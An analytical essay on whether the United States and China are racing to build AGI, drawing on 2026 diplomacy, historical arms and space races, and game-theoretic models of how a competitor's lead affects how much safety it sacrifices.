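Some Chinese companies share the most ambitious American companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it is less clear whether the Chinese government does. American officials often talk as if China as a whole shares it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's main goal, and DeepSeek also says it is trying to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. Translators sometimes render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many different tasks, so the instruction doesn't by itself show that the Party wants to build AGI.

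People who think China mainly wants to deploy AI can point to its AI Plus policy, which sets targets for how widely people use AI, its reluctance to buy the H200, and its much lower spending. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about an eighth of what Anthropic alone has committed to renting chips and servers, though Anthropic's contracts may run for longer. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently. Bauschard treats this gap as a reason to doubt the more panicked accounts of China's progress.

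Low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because export controls were meant to stop China from buying the chips it would spend the money on. A country that wanted AGI but couldn't get the hardware might also concentrate on applications for a while. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, which shows that they want more computing power than they can get at home, but they need it to run models for customers as well as to train new ones. Knowing how much of it goes into their largest training runs would be more useful.

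The H200 is harder to explain if the Chinese government is racing to AGI, because the government could get this better hardware and seems not to want much of it. On balance, the sacrifices the government has made fit self-reliance and deployment better than a sprint to AGI, though some leading Chinese companies would like to sprint. This isn't very reassuring for the long run, because a government that already has capable companies, its own chip industry and a plan to put AI everywhere could fairly quickly decide to pursue AGI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

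### Does talk of a race create one?

If China isn't racing to AGI, American talk of a race might persuade it to start. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which separates the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. Even if nobody is racing yet, officials who believe in a race may treat safety work as a luxury and cooperation as helping the enemy. When these officials say they intend to win, they give the other government a reason to speed up, which then looks like proof that there was a race all along.

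Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI or superintelligence. He adds that American claims of such a race could become true if China concludes that the United States wants a decisive advantage over it.

The history partly supports this, since each government used the other's published plans to justify its own. The Chinese plan of 2017 cited other countries' AI strategies as a reason for having one, and the American commission of 2021 cited China's ambition to lead the world within a decade as a reason for alarm. But the ZTE sanctions and the 2022 chip controls probably did more than any speech to make China want its own chips, and they would have alarmed China even if no American official had used the word "race".

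China's response to American talk in 2026 also counts against a simple version of the argument. Bessent described the stakes in about the strongest terms possible, yet China's leaders kept calling publicly for cooperation and announced no crash programme to build AGI. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they might not announce such a programme, and a large one takes time to organize.

The main reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry comes from real security interests, not from talk of a race. The two countries disagree about Taiwan, and each has to consider what the other's drones and hackers could do. Axios reported that in the weeks around the Beijing summit of May 2026, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Even if everyone stopped saying "AI race", American generals would still want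 cyber defences that China's hackers couldn't get through. Bauschard, who dislikes the race story, accepts this and thinks the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues.

Both sides may be right about different things. Security interests explain why two rival powers would compete over military AI, whatever they called the competition, but they don't explain why either must be first to AGI. An official could accept everything in the previous paragraph and conclude only that the United States needs better air defences and more secure software. The idea that one system will decide everything comes largely from AI companies and people who write about them, and it is the reason for competing that talk could plausibly spread from one country to the other.

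### A lead in what?

Amodei's case for pacing AI development depends on the American lead over China. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He says these projects would take risks with alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, the projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

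Bauschard objects that Amodei never defines the lead. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, and a model that leads in September may be second in October. Even a country with a large lead in models also needs minerals, factories and trained crews for its drones. He thinks the important gaps are specific ones that change what one country can do to the other, for example by letting it launch a cyberattack that the other can't detect or recover from.

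This is a serious problem for Amodei because the lead is supposed to determine how long companies can wait. Suppose American models are six months ahead at hacking, while Chinese factories are a year ahead in using AI-controlled robots. American companies might then be able to wait six months or not at all, depending on which gap the government measures. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead adds to the problem, because a government that always wants a larger lead will never give up any of it for safety.

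Amodei could answer that the lead in frontier models matters most, because these models will soon speed up research on robots, drones and everything else. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories and armies, we shouldn't assume that the United States will still control it. He accuses Amodei of worrying about uncontrollable AI in most of the essay but assuming that AI will be obedient whenever China comes up. That is a little unfair, since the first danger Amodei mentions in the passage about China is that Chinese projects will be careless about alignment. But the second, military domination, does require AI that obeys the Chinese government.

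A very large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On this view, Amodei's safety margin would give China a reason to act quickly.

### The US-China dialogue

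In 2024 Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more happened until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently drawn attention to that danger by withholding its Mythos model from the public so that hackers couldn't use it.

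Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September for the dialogue's first talks. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He then posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same way. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control, as Roytburg reports.

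On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. China's version of the announcement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange for November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither government promised to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts hoped its working groups would stop disputes from escalating.

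In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that the two countries should discuss AI rules that could apply worldwide, as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

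Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". His rhetoric had really changed since September, but he gave no details, and at the same press conference he promised to keep building data centres, KJZZ reports. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has Xi asking for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

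The talks suggest that both governments have become more afraid of accidents and of hackers no government controls. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents that break into Chinese or American infrastructure without orders. The government responsible would have to convince the other that it wasn't attacking. This risk is a good reason for a hotline, but it doesn't remove any of the reasons for competing, and Bessent says the military agreement has nothing to do with competition.

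China also has other reasons to talk. It gains standing by looking like the responsible power while Trump dismisses regulation. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi's main requests in September included looser American chip controls, according to Roytburg. Xi didn't get them, and the rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day he met Trump in Shenzhen.

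The dialogue has so far required very little of either government, so it is weak evidence that their motives have changed. A working incident channel would require more. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Companies would dislike reporting embarrassing failures that their government might pass on to a rival.

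Trump may also be willing to talk only because he thinks the United States is winning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times. If that is right, Trump could lose interest in joint guardrails as soon as a Chinese company catches up.

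## How did motives change in earlier arms and technology races?

The AI race is barely a decade old, and most of the documents that would show why governments and companies joined it are still secret. Older races have better records because archives have opened, some participants wrote memoirs, and President Kennedy taped his own meetings. The best-known mathematical model of an arms race assumes that motives never change, and we can test that assumption against these older cases.

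Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, developed the model after the First World War. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, quote his view that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". He described how fast a country arms with the equation

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

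Here x is the country's level of arms and y is its rival's. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to the rival's arms, so we can read it as fear. The number a measures how much the cost of the country's existing weapons slows further arming. The number g measures grievance, the hostility that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons. The rival has an equation of the same form.

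If the two countries are identical, x and y are always equal. Both countries stop arming when kx − ax + g = 0, so the resting level is x = g/(a − k). With g and a both equal to 1, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the resting level from 2 to 10. At k = 1 there is no resting level, because fear cancels the restraint from cost and grievance keeps pushing both countries' arms upwards. If the countries differ, low fear in one can offset high fear in the other. The race settles down as long as the product of the two cost numbers is greater than the product of the two fear numbers.

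The next table keeps a at 1. Its last column gives the level at which one country would settle if the other permanently gave up all its weapons.

| Fear (k) | Grievance (g) | Resting level of both countries | Level if the rival disarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Two very frightened countries end up with the same arms level as two very aggrieved countries, 10 each, so counting weapons wouldn't reveal the motive. But if one side disarmed, a frightened rival would reduce its arms to 1, while an aggrieved one would reduce them only to 5. Similarly, if an AI company stopped competing, a rival that had feared it would slow down more than one that needed revenue.

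Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to the model, since governments take time to gather intelligence, argue about budgets and build factories. Each country now responds late to both its rival's arms and its own costs. If the delay is too long, the two arsenals swing up and down by growing amounts and never settle, even when the cost numbers are large enough. For the identical countries above, the longest safe delay is π/(2(1 + k)). If time is in years, that is about twelve and a half months when k is 0.5 and about ten months when k is 0.9, so more frightened countries have less time to react. Faria and Martynyuk also found that an earlier researcher had set the limit three times too high.

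Critics have long complained that arms race theory pays too much attention to how the two sides react to each other. An essay from the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, argues that this focus hides the political reasons why states arm. In Richardson's terms, the theorists study k and neglect g. All of the above also treats k and g as constants, but the cases below suggest that both can change during a race, sometimes because of the race itself.

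### Battleships

In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in arms by two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He excluded build-ups that have nothing to do with a rival. For example, the United States expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to what any other power was doing, and a government may buy weapons to help an industry or reduce unemployment. His list of thirteen arms races since 1840 includes the naval race between Britain and Germany, which he dates from 1898 to 1912.

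Germany began building up its fleet partly for domestic reasons. Shipyards and steelmakers profited from the orders, and some conservatives hoped that a popular fleet would draw voters away from the socialists, though historians still argue about how much these reasons mattered. Germany didn't need dozens of battleships to defend itself against its most dangerous neighbours, France and Russia, which threatened it mainly by land. But Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted other countries to recognize Germany as a world power, and a great navy was a visible sign of that status. His naval secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, also expected that a fleet strong enough to do the Royal Navy serious damage would make Britain more accommodating.

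Britain's motive was much closer to Richardson's k. Britain imported a large share of its food by sea, and Germany was building its fleet across the North Sea. Britain's response then made Germany fear an attack it had previously had little reason to expect, in which the Royal Navy would destroy the new fleet in harbour before it was ready to fight. So Germany built ships to gain standing, and then needed more because of how Britain reacted.

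In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten heavy guns when most battleships had four. The new ship made every older battleship much less useful, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Countries that had been too far behind to catch up could now compete in building the new type almost from the start. Germany did so, and in 1909 public panic about the pace of German building pushed the British government into ordering eight dreadnoughts in one year.

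Germany couldn't keep up with this and also pay for its army. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and German generals expected to fight it and France at the same time. In 1912 and 1913 the German parliament passed two large army bills, the second of which added more than 100,000 soldiers. Huntington's list shows the same shift, with the naval race ending in 1912 and a land race between France and Germany running from 1911 until war broke out in 1914.

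By 1913, Germany had become more worried about being attacked on land and less willing to pay for naval prestige, which could have made it look less competitive to anyone who watched only the shipyards. Britain and Germany had tried and failed to negotiate a limit on battleships in 1912, so the race seems to have faded because Germany found something more urgent to spend money on.

Huntington also distinguished races in quantity, in which each side builds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which each side tries to invent better ones. He thought races in quality were less likely to end in war. A race in quantity requires more money and soldiers every year, until a government must either give up or use the weapons. A race in quality mainly occupies scientists and engineers, and because each side can usually copy the other's inventions, neither stays far ahead for long.

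The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987 and added a rough count of how long the listed races had lasted. The five that ended in war averaged about 5 years, the three that arms control influenced about 10, and the five that petered out about 20. The editor took this as some support for Huntington's claim that the danger of war falls as a race gets longer. But war ends an arms race, so races that lead to war will tend to be short whatever the cause. The naval race also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between races in quality and races in quantity, because the Dreadnought was an improvement in quality whose main effect was to start a new race in quantity.

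### The bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, began almost entirely out of fear. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) writes that none of the main countries in the war was sure a bomb was possible, but all of them knew the others might be working on one. Sagan adds that the United States built the bomb first because it spent more and made better technical and organizational choices, not because it wanted the bomb more than the others did.

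Germany had given up on building a bomb in time to use it in the war. The Americans learned this in late 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists following the Allied armies through Europe, captured a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that the German work was years behind.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed the atomic bomb, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. He doubted for some time that his presence was justified. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. *Rotblat Account* explains that his reason for joining no longer applied by the end of 1944, and that he left before Christmas. The fear that a rival will find a shortcut is hard to remove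 without captured documents, because a rival who seems far behind may know something you don't.

Almost nobody else left. Some scientists stayed because they had worked on the bomb for years and wanted to see whether it worked. Others thought it might end the war with Japan quickly. According to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive that holds an interview with Rotblat, the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, so his departure had little chance to influence his colleagues. We therefore don't know how many of them privately agreed with him.

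More important, the motive that disappeared in late 1944 belonged mainly to the scientists, while the people in charge had always had more than one reason for building the bomb. In September 1944, before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in a secret memorandum that they might use it against Japan. Rotblat recalled that in March of that year Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not publish this until 1985, so the exact words are uncertain, but they fit what Groves said elsewhere.

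Some of the project's scientists did object before the war ended. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt in 1939 to look into the bomb because of the danger from Germany, organized a petition in July 1945. He and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published his peace terms and Japan had refused them. The petition apparently never reached Truman. Most of the protest came from the project's Chicago laboratory, which had largely finished its work by then. Much less came from Los Alamos, where scientists were still rushing to complete the bomb. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people question a project's purpose more easily when they aren't busy finishing it.

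### From having the bomb to surviving an attack

The American bomb made the Soviet Union fear a nuclear-armed rival, just as the United States had stopped fearing one. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the heads of his own programme that "the balance has been destroyed" and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Sagan describes how the same reasoning can explain a chain of later programmes, with Britain and France responding to the Soviet threat, China to threats from the United States and later the Soviet Union, India to China, and Pakistan to India.

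Sagan calls this the security explanation and considers it "dangerously inadequate" on its own. His second explanation is domestic politics, in which officials, military services or politicians want the bomb because it helps them at home. The third is norms, in which a state wants the bomb as a symbol of being a modern great power, or gives it up because having one has become disreputable. He thinks each explanation fits some cases well and others badly. Others put more weight on security. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee from an ally have decided they need the bomb for their security.

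Once both superpowers had the bomb, they soon began to worry about whether their bombs would survive an attack. In the 1950s most American nuclear weapons were meant to be delivered by bombers, which were kept at a limited number of bases. An enemy that could destroy the bases in a surprise attack might be tempted to try, and a government that expected this might be tempted to strike first. From about 1960 the United States therefore put missiles in submarines and underground silos, and the Soviet Union later did the same.

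This was still a security motive, but it had a different stopping point. A country that only wants to have the bomb can stop when it gets one. A country that wants enough bombs that some would survive an attack may have to build more whenever its rival adds missiles or makes them more accurate. But submarines are very hard to find. Once a country has enough of them at sea, it can worry less about each new weapon on the other side, and Richardson's k ought to fall.

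The arsenals kept growing anyway, to about 31,000 American warheads in the late 1960s and about 40,000 Soviet ones in the 1980s, far more than either side needed to destroy the other after being attacked. False beliefs about a Soviet lead in missiles explain part of this. Sagan's domestic explanation for why states get the bomb may explain even better why these two built so many. The US Air Force, Navy and Army each wanted nuclear weapons of their own, because the service with the most important mission could expect the most money, and aerospace companies wanted the orders. In January 1961 President Eisenhower, a former general, warned in his farewell address about the influence of a "military-industrial complex". President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles when some Air Force commanders wanted several times as many.

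South Africa is a useful comparison because it gave up its nuclear weapons programme. It built six bombs in the 1980s, halted the programme in 1989 and destroyed the bombs in 1991. In 1993 President de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built them because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola, and that these threats had since faded. Another common explanation is that his government expected to hand over power to the black majority and didn't want to leave it nuclear weapons. Either way, a small secret programme was probably easier to close than one that employed people all over the country and had three armed services lobbying for it.

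The editor who reprinted Huntington's essay classed the nuclear race as mainly a competition over the quality of weapons, with the Soviet Union trying to catch up. Huntington had predicted that such races would not end in war, and this one didn't. But the race also produced tens of thousands of weapons, so it is hard to say that the emphasis on quality kept the peace. Both governments' fear of destruction explains the absence of war at least as well.

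### The Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a Moon landing. He also asked whether any other programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". In *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), Johnson replied that a Moon landing in 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the Americans could be ahead. Kennedy chose the Moon because he wanted to beat the Soviets at something and thought he could do it there.

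Kennedy was blunt about this in private. On 21 November 1962 he met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss whether spending roughly another $400 million would bring the Moon landing forward by six months. Webb doubted it would save much time. They also disagreed about the programme's purpose. Webb wanted the United States to be pre-eminent in space generally, while Kennedy wanted to reach the Moon before the Russians. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy called it "in a sense a race" and said that otherwise they shouldn't spend so much "because I'm not that interested in space". Kennedy switched on the tape recorder himself, but he was probably being sincere, since he had little reason to perform for it and the remark was unlikely to impress posterity.

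At the time, the United States had no solid evidence that the Soviets were trying to land anyone on the Moon. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the Soviets had not yet committed to a landing and didn't think the Americans were serious about one. Kennedy feared coming second in rocketry generally, because Soviet rockets were more powerful, and he turned that fear into a race to the Moon that the Soviets had not yet entered.

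The contractors had their own reasons to hurry. The aircraft company McDonnell had engineers coming free from the Phantom fighter and wanted to spend $25 million a month on the Gemini spacecraft, a step on the way to Apollo, but Webb allowed only $16 million. Boeing's president offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, when NASA's plan called for 3,900. The companies' reasons didn't depend on who reached the Moon first. Webb could refuse them because NASA was paying, and he told Kennedy that a crash programme would make it harder to control the companies' costs.

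By September 1963 Kennedy's original reason was weakening. The Soviets had done nothing spectacular since June, when they launched the first woman into space, and Congress was about to cut NASA's budget. In August he had told the Soviet ambassador that scientific prestige "was not very important". On 18 September he told Webb that putting a man on the Moon was "a stunt" unless it had some military justification, and asked how they could give it one. JFK Library (2011), which released the tape, contrasts his uneasy tone with his far more optimistic public statements. Kennedy seems to have wanted a security reason because voters and Congress would pay for one. But McNamara, who would have had to vouch for it, didn't think Apollo had much military value.

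Two days later Kennedy proposed a joint mission to the Moon at the United Nations. He had made a similar offer privately to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961. NASA reads the offers as quiet attempts to back out of his commitment. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011), by a historian who wrote a book about Kennedy and the Moon race, argues that the September tape shows him trying to protect Apollo from its critics, not to back out. The timing of the first offer supports a third reading, that Kennedy may have been willing to share the landing with the Soviets all along. He made that offer only ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing to Congress, before the costs had grown or the public had lost interest. But he would have risked little by making it if he expected Khrushchev to turn it down.

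Apollo didn't need a new justification after Kennedy's assassination on 22 November. Officials met on 30 November to finish a review of how to justify the space programme on military grounds, and decided to continue Apollo unchanged, without restating its aims. It had become a memorial to Kennedy, and many people now worked on it. The number of contractor employees working for NASA grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, and Webb spent Apollo's money in ways that built a powerful group of supporters, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a NASA history.

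NASA's budget peaked at $5.2 billion in 1965, four years before the landing, but that isn't strong evidence that the government had lost interest by then. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that the cost of a large space project normally peaks during development, before anything flies. The end of the programme is better evidence. NASA landed six crews on the Moon and then stopped, saying in its budget request in 1973 that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. NASA survived, but hundreds of thousands of jobs and Webb's political skill weren't enough to keep the Moon landings going once the country had won the race.

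### What carries over to AI

In several of these races, a new rival replaced an old one. American officials turned their attention from Germany to Japan and the Soviet Union, and German generals turned theirs from Britain back to Russia and France. A new rival could replace Germany because the same bomb would work against any enemy. This is even more true of AI, since the same model can compete with another company's chatbot and find security flaws in another country's software. OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google, and by 2026 American companies were competing with one another and also citing China as a rival. Nobody running the Manhattan Project had promised to stop if Germany had no bomb, so if a company says it must race because of one particular rival, we should ask what it would do if that rival stopped.

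An organisation can also outlive its purpose, and this seems more likely to happen to the AI companies than it was to NASA. Apollo cost $25.8 billion over 13 years, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and Anthropic alone has committed more than that to chips and servers. The government was Apollo's only customer, so the programme ended when Congress and the White House stopped wanting it, whereas an AI company can have millions of customers. AI also has nobody in the position of Webb, who held McDonnell and Boeing back because he controlled the money and wanted to spend less of it. Nvidia and Amazon both invest in AI companies and sell them computing power, so they gain twice when the companies build more.

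These cases are biased towards projects that kept going, however, because people write less about programmes that closed quietly when the reason for them disappeared. Examples include South Africa's bomb programme and Germany's, where officials decided during the war that a bomb would take too long and put their resources elsewhere. An AI developer might similarly drop out if it decided the prize was too far away to be worth pursuing.

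The weakening of the motive to compete once someone has won is the change least likely to carry over to AI. Everyone could see who had landed on the Moon, and losing caused the Soviets some embarrassment. AI has no agreed finish line, and a company that announced it had reached AGI would still want to sell a better model six months later. Governments that think the loser of an AI race will be at the winner's mercy would also have far more reason to keep competing than the Soviets had after 1969.

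Being first in AI could become less valuable even if nobody wins the race. Cheap open models already limit how long a company can charge a high price for being ahead, and if they caught up completely with the leading models, being first would be worth much less. Huntington thought copying had this effect in arms races over the quality of weapons. His argument would fail if recursive self-improvement let the leader pull away faster than others could copy it. His argument also concerns the risk of war, so it is little reason to worry less about accidents, which seem more likely with a new kind of system than with another copy of an old one. A new way of training AI that made today's huge data centres much less important would erase part of the leader's advantage, as the Dreadnought did to Britain's lead in older battleships, and companies and countries that had given up might decide to try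 again.

None of the earlier races is a good guide to how competitors act when they fear their own technology could turn on them. British admirals feared German battleships but not their own, and that fear was a reason to build more. If companies and governments came to fear their own AI systems as much as each other's, they would all have a reason to slow down at the same time. The closest parallel in these cases is the Chicago scientists, who came to fear what their own side would do with the bomb more than what Germany might do. They had hardly any influence on the decision, partly because secrecy kept their objections from the public. AI researchers can quit and explain why in the newspapers, which gives them a better chance of influencing decisions than Rotblat had.

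## Does being ahead or behind change how much risk a competitor takes?

Kennedy chose the Moon when the United States was behind in rocketry, and Germany built dreadnoughts when the new design gave it a chance to catch up with Britain. Both countries responded mainly by spending more. An AI company that is behind can also save time by testing less, which may put other people in danger. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this choice mathematically but disagree about whether the danger is greatest when rivals are level or when one is some way behind.

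### Undercutting a careful leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's s is the chance that its AI works safely, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because nobody uses their AI.

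A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety level s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, so it expects s(1 − e). To win, the laggard has to make up the whole lead by cutting safety, which means choosing a level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader if

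s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader stays ahead by choosing a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead (D) | Risk of disaster at e = 1 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The laggard takes more risk than the leader, with a safety level that is always lower by the size of the lead, and both take more risk as the gap closes. The laggard never wins, but its willingness to cut corners forces the leader to cut them too. If enmity is 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk rises from 70 to 90 percent. Halving enmity while the lead stays at 0.3 reduces the risk from 70 to 40 percent.

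Amodei's claim that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead matches this model when e is 1, because the leader's safety then equals its lead. When e is lower, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because a laggard that finds the leader's victory tolerable won't abandon all its precautions to prevent it.

With more teams, the second-best team is usually closer to the best. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, this smaller lead raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. The teams would be safer if none of them knew any team's capability, including its own.

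The payoffs also imply that the leader can be better off losing to a more careful rival than winning, an odd consequence that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, so it expects a payoff of 0.2. If it could bind itself to full safety, the laggard would win with a safety level of almost 0.9, and the leader would expect half of that, or about 0.45. But the leader can't get this result without a credible commitment, because once the laggard had settled on that level, the leader could win by cutting its own safety very slightly.

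These percentages depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and a team with full precautions is certain not to, so they aren't forecasts. A real company also can't measure its lead in units of safety. The more useful result is that a lead lets a company be more careful, and how much more depends on how badly the laggard wants to stop the leader from winning.

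### Why a laggard might give up

Economists who study races for patents often find that the laggard stops trying. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole gave an extreme version of this result in 1983. Suppose two drug companies need to finish the same ten experiments, and one is an experiment ahead. The leader can match any pace the laggard sets, so the laggard will lose and waste whatever it spends. If the laggard sees this, it drops out immediately, and the leader can take its time. The laggard has a reason to stay in the race if it can get ahead without the leader noticing, or if one lucky discovery could take it past the leader.

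In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers added luck to models of races with several stages. In their model, the leader tries harder than the laggard, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found a similar pattern for firms that compete by improving their products. Firms that are level with each other innovate to escape fierce competition, but a laggard may expect too little profit from catching up to try. In data on British firms, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

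The laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such reason to give up. Research costs money even if a company loses, whereas skimping on safety can harm the laggard only if it wins.

AI companies are deciding both whether to keep investing and how much to test. A company that is behind could decide that the next model isn't worth the money, as patent-race theory suggests. But dropping out saves much less if the company is already committed to paying for chips, as Anthropic is. Such a company may instead try to catch up by testing less, since that seems to add no expense.

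Competitors can also try harder without taking more risk. For example, two evenly matched companies might both hire more engineers without either testing less. So patent-race theorists' finding that competition is fiercest between close rivals is stronger evidence that close races are fast than that they are dangerous.

### The laggard that still has a chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race between two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can use the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or wait. A state at level 2 can also use a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers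 both states' payoffs by 1, losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, and winning leaves the winner's payoff unchanged.

When one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1, the one behind has no weaker version it can use instead. Anything it tries will be rushed. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it may become more careful.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. Let e be the harm it suffers from losing, on a scale where winning is 0 and disaster is 1. If it rushes, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from rushing is 0.2 + 0.6e, which is less than e if e is above 0.5. If the laggard's technology is so weak that its chance of winning is only 5 percent, and the chance of disaster is still 20 percent, it should rush only if e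 is above 0.8.

Stafford and colleagues find this pattern in the full model too. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. They compare the laggard in this case to a runner who is slightly too far behind to win honestly but would win by taking a shortcut. When either enmity or the technology's effectiveness is lower, the laggard prefers to wait, and the tie is more dangerous. If both are low enough, neither state acts until it is safe.

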